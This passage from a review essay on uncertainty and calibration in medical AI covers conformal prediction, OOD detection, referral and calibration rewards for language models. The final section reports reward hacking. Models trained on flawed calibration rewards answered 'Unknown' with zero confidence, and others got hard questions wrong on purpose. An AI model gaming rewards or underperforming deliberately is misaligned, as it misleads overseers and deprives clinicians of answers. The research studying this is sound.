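Reweighting changed which patients the model referred but hardly changed how well it ranked patients overall. Referral raised AUROC in 10 of the 25 conditions for the standard version and in 21 for the reweighted version.

The likely reason is that reweighting raises the predicted risks. For gastrointestinal bleeding, the published errors imply an average predicted risk of about 40%, though only 7% of patients had it. Patients with predicted risks near 50% are then the ones the model can't classify clearly, and referring them to clinicians leaves the clearer cases with higher or lower predicted risks.

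Reweighting made the probabilities much worse. Giving every patient the average risk for each condition would produce a Brier score of about 0.157, if the test patients resembled those in training. The standard model beats that score, but the reweighted model doesn't. Reweighting therefore damaged calibration but improved the results after referral, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that poor calibration caused the decline.

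Fixed-bin ECE missed most of the damage to calibration. The paper's formula compares confidence in the more likely answer with accuracy, so a patient with a stated risk of 30% ("no", 70% confident) shares a bin with one at 70% ("yes", 70% confident). When stated risks are too high, the "no" answers are right more than 70% of the time and the "yes" answers less, so the two errors cancel. The version with equal-sized bins seems to use the stated risk of the condition, which would explain why its value is four times as large.

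A hospital could probably get much of the benefit without distorting the probabilities by keeping the standard model and referring the patients closest to the treatment threshold for each condition, instead of those closest to 50%. The study did not try this.

### Which conclusions survive

An overall ECE of 2% is an average, so it is little evidence that a model can find the patients with a particular condition. MedFuse could barely do so for several conditions. Combining records with X-rays improved the ranking but not the calibration, since the model that used records alone had the lowest ECE.

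The decline after referral is also real, but its meaning is narrower. A ward that used the remaining predictions to decide whom to examine next would have a less useful list for most of the rarer conditions. A low-entropy prediction also does not mean that the patient is safe. Someone with a bleed and a predicted risk of 5% would not be referred to a clinician, and the bleed could go unnoticed.

The evidence does not support the claim that miscalibration causes these failures, or that the error among sick patients is a warning sign of it. That error and the results after referral both depend on prevalence and on how well the model separates sick patients from the rest, so they would be correlated even if every model were calibrated. The study also cannot show whether referral protects patients, because it does not report how many sick patients were referred to clinicians or how many were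 left with the model. Its data come from a single hospital.

### Finding errors in medical images

Researchers working with images usually ask whether a confidence score can identify the model's mistakes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measures this with a version of AUROC that compares correct decisions with wrong ones, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. A model can have a high AUROC for detecting disease but a low one for detecting its own errors.

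Much of the work concerns segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. Researchers judge an outline by its Dice score, which is twice its overlap with an expert's outline divided by the sum of the two outlines' sizes. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

The network gives a probability for every pixel, and these must be combined into one score for the scan. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the method of combining them strongly affected how well the score detected failures. For example, if a network is unsure about all 500 pixels of a small tumour and sure about a million pixels of background, its average confidence over the whole image will look almost perfect. The paper adds that existing scores don't specify how much of an image a reviewer should look at,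 or what share of the errors the reviewer would then miss.

*Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) derives a single score from how quickly the outlined volume shrinks as the allowed uncertainty is reduced. The score correlated strongly with Dice in the paper's tests, which included part of the hippocampus. But the scans it flagged as unusual had Dice scores only 0.05 to 0.08 lower than the rest on average, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for an older method. A reviewer of the flagged scans would find somewhat worse outlines, and perhaps few outright failures.

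The worst failures may produce no warning. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tests models on CT and MRI scans, calculates uncertainty within the region the model has outlined, so there is no score when the model misses an organ entirely. The paper leaves these cases out of its detection results and reports them separately as undetectable. A hospital would need a different check for them, such as comparing the model's output against a list of the organs that should appear in each type of scan.

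*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) found that pooling data from different hospitals can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 scans at one hospital and 40 of 100 at another. A score that depended only on which hospital a scan came from would have an AUROC of about 0.75 for detecting failures in the pooled data. Within each hospital, it would do no better than chance because every scan would get the same score, so it wouldn't help staff choose which scans to review.

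### Calibration in patient subgroups

Errors can cancel across groups of patients just as they do within bins. Suppose 1,000 patients have a stated risk of 20% and 200 of them have the condition. If half are under 65 and 50 of those have it, the true risk is 10% for the younger patients and 30% for the older ones. The reliability table shows no gap, but doctors who rely on the stated risk will overtreat the younger patients and undertreat the older ones.

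Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, define calibration within groups as the stated risk matching the observed frequency in each group. They note that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. For example, if a condition is more common in older patients, a model calibrated for both age groups will usually raise more false alarms among healthy older patients than among healthy younger ones.

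Calibration is hard to check in small groups. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports results by age for a model of five-year breast-cancer risk. Among 63 patients aged 40 to 50, the AUROC of 0.969 and ECE of 4.7% look excellent, but the calibration slope was 0.23 when it should be 1. If the paper calculated the slope in the usual way, from log-odds, a patient whose predicted odds were 100 times another's had only about three times the actual odds.

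The paper nevertheless concludes that no subgroup had a severely distorted slope. That figure means the good ECE can't be taken as reassurance. It doesn't prove that the model is badly calibrated for these women, because the group had about 11 events and one or two confident mistakes could have produced the figure.

Auditors also have to decide which groups to examine. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, most methods with statistical guarantees check a fixed list of groups and need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. The paper uses a newer test that searches all the subgroups in the audit data in one pass and needs fewer samples. The test still can't find problems in groups missing from the audit data.

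Referral can widen differences in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found cases where withholding uncertain answers raised average accuracy while accuracy in the worst-served group fell. Even when accuracy rose in every group, it tended to rise most where it was already highest.

This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. If it has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, it will confidently miss collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet. Referring low-confidence cases to clinicians then removes many correct answers and keeps these errors. In the 2020 experiments, models trained to be about equally accurate across groups before any referral did much better, and withholding their uncertain answers improved accuracy in every group. That training requires knowing each patient's group,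 so in this example someone would have to label which X-rays showed a drain.

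## Uncertainty estimates when patients, hospitals or equipment change

Referring uncertain cases to a clinician protects patients only if the model becomes less certain about out-of-distribution (OOD) patients, meaning those unlike the patients in its training data, but many neural networks become more certain about them.

### Why a model can be confident far from its training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore a series of straight pieces joined at bends, and the final piece continues in the same direction however far the input goes.

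Suppose a network predicts the risk of death from blood lactate alone, in mmol/L, and has learned this rule:

log-odds of death = −3 + ReLU(lactate − 1) − 0.5 × ReLU(lactate − 5)

| Lactate entered | Log-odds | Stated risk | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10 | 3.5 | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| 18 | 7.5 | 99.94% | 0.007 bits |

Suppose the network moves to a hospital that records lactate in mg/dL, where a reading of 2 mmol/L appears as 18. A patient with nearly normal lactate gets a predicted risk of 99.94% instead of 12%. The entropy falls almost to zero, so a system that refers its most uncertain cases would not refer this one.

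Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove in *Know Your Limits* that this behaviour is general. A ReLU network divides all possible patients into a finite number of regions and applies a straight-line rule in each. If one measurement keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the patient eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, the network's score for each outcome rises or falls in a straight line, provided that none of the slopes is zero, and the probabilities that the softmax function computes from these scores level off. If the slopes also differ, the probability of one outcome approaches 100%.

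The proof also covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but for these it shows only that the entropy, the mutual information and the variance between models each settle at a fixed level, which need not be low. If four of five networks predict a 100% risk for extreme lactate and the fifth predicts 0%, the mutual information is 0.72 bits and the patient stands out. But networks trained on the same records, in which high lactate usually accompanies death, will probably all predict a risk near 100%, so the mutual information will be close to zero. In the paper's synthetic examples, ordinary ensembles had large regions of constant uncertainty far from the data. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the networks to differ.

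The proof covers only measurements that can grow without limit, so it leaves out data such as diagnosis codes. It also doesn't directly cover the more common kind of out-of-distribution patient, whose readings are each ordinary but form an unfamiliar combination.

### The 2020 tests on hospital records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether models were less certain about a group of patients left out of their training data than about familiar patients. The groups they left out included newborns, Black patients, emergency admissions, and people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders. The models predicted death in hospital from 588 features of the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU, a database covering many American hospitals.

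The researchers scored each method with a version of AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD patient gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. They tested single networks (with and without temperature scaling), Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble. For comparison, they added two models trained on patients' records without the outcomes. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record, and tends to rebuild unfamiliar records badly. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) estimates how likely a record is.

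The methods distinguished only the newborns, who differed from the other patients in more features than any other group did. Every method failed on the remaining groups, although the autoencoder and PPCA performed better than the others.

In a second test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by a factor of between 10 and 10,000. Detection should have become easier as the factor grew, but most methods' detection scores fell far below 0.5. The exceptions were the autoencoder, PPCA, the anchored ensemble and variational inference. Variational inference predicted death poorly on MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the anchored ensemble and 0.85 for an ordinary network.

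### What newer detectors achieve

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran similar tests with 24 detectors on newer versions of the data. The table gives the detection AUROC for five of those detectors. In the last three columns, the familiar patients were, respectively, those in a heart and vascular unit, Caucasian patients and people over 70.

| Detector | Other database, trained on eICU | Other database, trained on MIMIC-IV | Other care units | Other ethnic groups | Aged 70 or under |
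|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, simple network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| Low confidence, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.484 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.611 | 0.516 |

A score of 0.134 means the simple network was more confident about the OOD patient in 87% of pairs. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, avoided the most severe overconfidence, but in a small demonstration its confidence still rose in some directions away from the data.

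The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a patient lies from the average, accounting for correlations between features. In the lactate example, if the average and standard deviation were both 2, an entry of 18 would be eight standard deviations away and easy to detect. A normalising flow, which estimates how common each kind of record is, scored perfectly in one test and worse than guessing in another, so a hospital can't choose a detector from a single published score.

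The near-perfect scores in the database tests may partly reflect differences in how hospitals record data. Ulmer and colleagues found that MIMIC-III and eICU hardly overlapped when plotted together. A detector that flags every patient at a new hospital is correct each time, but it doesn't help staff decide whose prediction to check. Such a detector is more useful as a single test before installation.

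Subtle changes remain hard to detect. None of the 24 detectors scored above 0.57 for age, perhaps because patients on either side of 70 have much in common. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied a single measurement by 10, the best score was 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) tests models that predict survival from medical scans when equipment settings such as slice thickness and tube current change. The predictions generally became less accurate, but four standard detectors had average scores of only 0.41 to 0.49. Another detector, HazardDev, was more robust.

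### What happens to stated uncertainty

Detecting unfamiliar patients matters less if the model's ordinary uncertainty still identifies its mistakes. Results on this vary with the type of shift.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (2021) found that adding noise to recordings in a COVID-19 detection task increased errors but lowered stated uncertainty. Ensembles performed best of the five methods tested. Temperature scaling did not keep calibration error low, because the researchers had fitted it to clean data.

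*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) found that ensembles and Bayesian layers severely underestimated epistemic uncertainty on intensive-care records. The paper attributes this to a strong bias in the range of functions the networks learn, which would make their predictions differ too little for unfamiliar patients.

Results for Bayesian methods were more encouraging on cancer samples. In 2023, researchers trained four networks to use a cancer's gene activity to identify the organ where it began. All four were about 97% accurate on samples like those in training, but only 80% to 82% accurate on samples from other sources, many of them from cancers that had spread. On these new samples, an ensemble made almost as many mistakes as an ordinary network, but its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy,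 was 5% rather than 16%.

A change of hospital can reduce accuracy without increasing calibration error. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) trained a network to classify retinal scans as healthy or as showing one of three diseases, adding artificial noise to make it less sensitive to the scanner. They trained it on scans from several centres and tested it, without adjustment, on two other collections. The one from Tehran included only two of the diseases.

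| | Collection from several scanner makers | Hospital in Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 74.2% |
| Calibration error | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Errors found in the most uncertain quarter of scans | 59.7% | 44.4% |

Calibration error was lower in Tehran even though the network made more than three times as many mistakes. The most uncertain quarter of scans contained 44.4% of the errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance, but more than half the errors were in scans with lower uncertainty. The Tehran hospital used the same scanner model as the training centres, so differences in patients, scanning procedures or labelling must have mattered more in this case than the scanner model.

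The most favourable result concerns gradual change. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) used quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 records, measured epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, and flagged new patients whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile for the training period. Predictions for the other patients were consistently more accurate and hardly deteriorated over time, and the flagged patients accounted for most of the errors.

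The benefit of such a threshold depends on how many patients it flags. It is set to flag 5% of the training-period patients, but after a shift it could flag 10% or 60%. If it flags 60% of patients and catches 60% of the errors, it does no better than flagging patients at random, and clinicians have to review most of the patients.

This result is consistent with the ReLU proof, which concerns extreme values, where the networks' outputs no longer change with the input. The patients here came from the same national data source, and new quarters may have differed only moderately from old ones.

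### Unusual patients and wrong predictions

The two kinds of test also measure different things. A detector of OOD patients should pick out unusual people, while an uncertainty estimate is most useful if it picks out wrong predictions. Unusual patients are not always the ones the model gets wrong. A model trained only on men may predict deaths among women accurately, and it may be wrong about a man who closely resembles thousands of others in its training data.

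Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are unusual and the model is wrong about 20% of them, compared with 10% of the other 900. It makes 20 errors among the unusual patients and 90 among the rest. A perfect detector of unusual patients would catch only 20 of the 110 errors (18%), and 80 of its 100 warnings would be about correct predictions.

In *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) found that on MIMIC-III, ensembles were best at giving high uncertainty to the predictions most likely to be wrong, but poor at detecting out-of-distribution patients. An autoencoder was better at detecting these patients.

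In the cancer tests, 40 samples came from acral melanoma, a skin cancer of the palms, soles and nail beds that was missing from the training data. All four networks labelled all 40 as ordinary skin melanoma, with little uncertainty. The label was wrong by the study's definition, but the two cancers are closely related. The danger of such a mistake would depend on whether they need different treatment.

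A hospital may therefore need signals of both unfamiliarity and uncertainty. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain-activity recordings, criticises earlier work for testing detectors separately from the predictions they are meant to protect. It finds that the two signals provide complementary information and proposes combining them.

### The conformal guarantee

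Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. This frequency is called coverage, a term that has a different meaning in selective prediction.

The method starts with *n* calibration patients, whose diagnoses are known and who took no part in training. Each gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis

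The developer picks an acceptable miss rate, α, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. As You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, set out, the threshold *q* is the score in position

r = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

For a new patient, the system returns every diagnosis whose score is at most *q*. With 99 calibration patients and a miss rate of 10%, *r* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 10% for a clot in the lung, the set would contain pneumonia and heart failure.

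The set misses the true diagnosis only if the new patient's score is above *q*. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. In general, the chance is at least r/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α.

The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. De Jong and colleagues note that a poor uncertainty score still achieves the promised coverage, but the sets may always contain many answers.

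The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the same group of patients is equally likely to appear in any order. Patients drawn at random from one hospital over the same period satisfy this condition, but including a patient from another hospital or one scanned on a new machine may violate it. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration patients, the true coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

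### What an average can hide

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all patients. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of 900 common patients and 45% of 100 rare ones. Then 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 sets are correct, which meets the 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the right answer for 55% of the rare patients.

The gap can be much larger in real data. You et al. predicted deaths in intensive care using eICU records from 82 hospitals. With one of their models, overall coverage was 89.5%, close to the 90% target, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. A clinician who trusted the overall figure would have been falsely reassured about most of those patients.

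When coverage is uneven, average coverage can also change with the mix of patients. Suppose 10% of patients die, and coverage is 16% for them and 98% for survivors, so overall coverage is about 90%. If the death rate doubles and nothing else changes, overall coverage falls to about 82%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the effect by resampling test images to change how common each diagnosis is. The coverage guarantee failed even though the images came from the original data.

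Larger shifts can break the guarantee. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, coverage fell from about 97% to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%, when the models were applied to patients in a MIMIC database. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and that answer was wrong for about three quarters of them.

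The paper recommends monitoring conformal coverage to detect distribution shift, because a drop in coverage is easy to interpret. But a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the true diagnoses. Until then, a model that gives a single diagnosis for each patient looks confident and seems to be working well, even if its coverage has fallen.

### Correcting for a shift

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, sets a separate threshold for each kind of patient. In the example, the 100 rare patients would no longer share a threshold with the 900 common ones. The hospital has to define the groups in advance and have enough calibration patients in each. With a 90% target, a group of eight is too small because *r* would be 9 and the method would return every possible answer.

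Group thresholds carry over to a new hospital only if the scores within each group follow the same pattern there. A study by You and colleagues grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement. Across six combinations of data and model, this reduced the worst gap between actual and target coverage in those groups by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Grouping by predicted risk did better across a wider range of groups.

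The improvement was smaller when the researchers judged each eICU hospital separately, and one model did slightly worse, possibly by chance. Averaging across hospitals can hide errors, since coverage of 80% at one and 100% at another averages 90%. The researchers also calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, which raised coverage among eICU patients who died to 90.8%. However, 63.7% of all patients then got a set containing both death and survival, which gives the doctor no prediction.

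Weighted calibration keeps one threshold but counts some calibration patients more than others. Each patient's weight is

share of such patients at the new hospital / share of such patients at the old one.

If the rare patients make up half of a new hospital's intake instead of a tenth, the correction gives each of them a weight of 5 and each common patient a weight of 0.56. Coverage would fall to 70% (half of 95% plus half of 45%) without this correction. The weighting restores average coverage to 90%, although coverage may still be lower for the rare patients than for the common ones.

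The hospital can estimate these shares without knowing any diagnoses. But the correction assumes that similar patients have the same chance of disease in both places, and weighting cannot make up for a kind of patient missing from the calibration data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the original work on weighting studied shifts where the relevant probabilities were known. In medicine, somebody has to estimate them from many features, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee.

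The same paper tested a method that adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, using business records disrupted by COVID-19. The method restored average coverage after a severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative. Such a method also needs to receive outcomes promptly, which is often not possible in hospitals.

The most direct correction is to recalibrate with data from local patients. Chutani and Yalavarthy set a coverage target of 95% for their retinal networks, but coverage in Tehran was between 75% and 88% for the networks trained on the multi-centre scans. After they recalibrated with labelled scans from 10% of the Tehran patients, coverage rose to about 95% for all five networks.

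Recalibration also made the answers less decisive. For the noise-trained network, the share of scans with a single diagnosis fell from 90% to 30%, and the average set grew from 1.08 to 1.79 diagnoses. The paper calls these sets compact, but there were only three possible diagnoses. Recalibration corrected the network's uncertainty estimates but did not improve its diagnoses, so clinicians would still have to decide most cases themselves.

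### SAFER and treatment recommendations

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to sepsis treatment. The system reads measurements and clinical notes, and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, much as the AI Clinician does. It learns to predict which treatment doctors gave. The researchers assume that the doctors' choices are a reliable guide for patients who survived but an uncertain one for patients who died, since the treatment may have contributed to the death.

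SAFER has two prediction modules, one of which learns only from survivors. The uncertainty score, κ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two modules' treatment probabilities for a patient. A recommendation counts as unreliable if κ is at or above a chosen limit, *c*.

A second model estimates κ from the patient's record, and the system compares that estimate with those for unreliable cases in the calibration data. This comparison gives a conformal p-value, which is small when few unreliable cases had an estimate as low as this patient's. The system then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which recommendations to show. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* where the p-value is at most αk/m, and shows the recommendations up to that position. With five patients, an α of 10% and p-values of 0.005, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the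 limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system shows the first three recommendations.

Shen and colleagues prove that, on average, no more than a share α of the recommendations shown will be unreliable, meaning that κ, which measures disagreement between two modules, exceeds *c*. They say this lets clinicians trust that the share of incorrect recommendations is limited, but the proof doesn't show this, because both modules could agree on a harmful dose.

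It is also unclear why κ needs a statistical guarantee. Software can calculate the score for any patient from the two modules, without knowing the outcome or the treatment given, and could withhold recommendations that score above the limit. Conformal selection is more useful for quantities that are unknown at the time of the decision, such as harm to the patient.

The choice of *c* makes a large difference. With *c* at 0.1, the strictest limit tested, SAFER accepted almost none of the reliable recommendations until α, the permitted share of unreliable recommendations among those shown, reached 70%. With looser limits, it accepted nearly all of them at much lower values of α. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed point at which the two sets of probabilities differ meaningfully, so a hospital could meet its target by loosening the definition of "unreliable".

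They also report that the recommendations would reduce estimated mortality by 39% on MIMIC-III and 46% on MIMIC-IV. These figures come from old records and have the same weaknesses as other estimates of treatments that patients never received. The proof assumes that calibration and test patients come independently from the same population, and the researchers met this condition by splitting each database at random. They did not test whether the limit on unreliable recommendations holds at another hospital.

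## Penalties and stated confidence in medical language models

SAFER withholds a sepsis recommendation when its two prediction modules disagree. There are more ways to measure a language model's uncertainty, because the model calculates a probability for each token it generates and can also state a numerical confidence in its answer. RL can make these signals more or less reliable, depending on what is rewarded.

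### Four signals for one question

A 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. The most likely diagnosis is an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. The figures in this example are invented.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these token probabilities along the phrase "aortic dissection" might give 40%, but that is the probability of this exact wording. Other names for the same condition have their own probabilities, which the 40% leaves out. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each diagnosis has a single letter.

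A user can also ask for a stated confidence, in words or on a scale from 0 to 100. The model generates this as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the token probabilities.

Agreement requires repeated answers. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so ten attempts might come out like this:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | 4 | Dissection |
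| Dissection of the aorta | 2 | Dissection |
| A tear in the wall of the aorta | 1 | Dissection |
| Heart attack | 2 | Heart attack |
| Myocardial infarction | 1 | Heart attack |

The most common wording accounts for 40% of the answers, but the most common meaning accounts for 70%. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, software groups answers that imply each other, then calculates the entropy across the groups. Here the groups contain 70% and 30% of the answers, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. Counting the five wordings separately would give 2.12 bits and make the model look far less certain. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the method to repeated lists of possible diagnoses and sends a case for review when the entropy exceeds a limit.

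*Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal an error it makes every time. If all ten answers were "heart attack", the semantic entropy would be zero, but the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors give for some heart attacks could kill this patient.

No uncertainty signal is best everywhere. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) compared several on trivia questions with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.82) than token probabilities (0.78) or stated confidence (0.59). The order was less clear in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which used medical image questions. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement for three of four open models, but most of the differences were about as large as the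 standard deviation.

### When answering pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model can never raise its expected score by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found this kind of scoring in nine of ten popular benchmarks. They propose picking a threshold t and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

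If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so the result is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. If the 70% agreement in the chest-pain example were accurate, the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

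The rule also works in reverse, so a penalty of L implies a threshold of L/(1 + L). If a wrong diagnosis does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Someone has to choose that ratio, and it would differ between a rash and a suspected dissection.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule on a different scale, notes that the incentive does not give a model an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 journal version of their paper, Kalai's team added the scoring rule to 4,326 general-knowledge questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the penalty for an error rose, but each scored below zero when the penalty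 was 3 or 9 points, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again on general knowledge. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so they must have withheld many correct answers. They were responding to the wording of the instruction, though a hospital that saw 91% abstention might mistake it for caution.

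Moon also used software outside the model to decide whether to give the model's answer. The software asked the model whether its answer was true, converted the probability of "true" into an estimated chance of being right, and compared that estimate with the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on another, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line.

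*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions, found that most models became more uncertain when they were given the option to abstain. An uncertainty threshold for referral that was set on ordinary exam questions, which lack that option, may therefore be wrong for a clinical version that offers it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the confidence figure itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

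reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the squared error averages

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. So for a given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 points for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the whole reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also earns a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

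This reward is closely related to the abstention threshold, because stating 70% confidence is like answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that summing the scores over all thresholds t, with any positive weights that keep the total finite, gives a reward that favours both accuracy and accurate confidence. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the formula that Damani and colleagues use.

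### Wrong answers with perfect calibration

Without the point for a correct answer, the best average reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The easiest way for a model to reach that maximum is to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their data sets. Hackable rewards of this sort led the model to give the perfectly calibrated but useless reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

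Doubling the weight on the squared error is a milder mistake, but it is harder to notice. The best average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then earns more reward by getting difficult questions wrong on purpose and attempting only the easy ones. On reading questions with some of the source text missing, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 21.0% with a correctness-only reward to 9.6% with the doubled weight, while accuracy on the easiest group fell from 62.7% to 53.0%. With the original weight, accuracy on the hardest group was 20.3%.

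Doubling the weight reduced accuracy to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed it on another. The formula shows that a loophole exists, but not whether a model will learn to exploit it during training. In medicine, clinicians most need answers in difficult cases, and overall calibration would not show that the model no longer attempted them.

### From trivia to medical exams

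Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a logarithmic reward, log(q) for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, with limits to keep the reward finite. This reward is also highest on average when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. On its own it would reward deliberate errors, so the researchers have the model write its answer first and then reward only the stated confidence. They trained Llama 3 on trivia and tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on general reading questions and did not test it on medical ones.

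| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions like those in training | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3% |
| Six other general data sets | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 46% |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21% |
| Trivia | None | 63.1% | 34.6% |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 2.3% |
| MedQA | None | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 51.6% | 11.5% |

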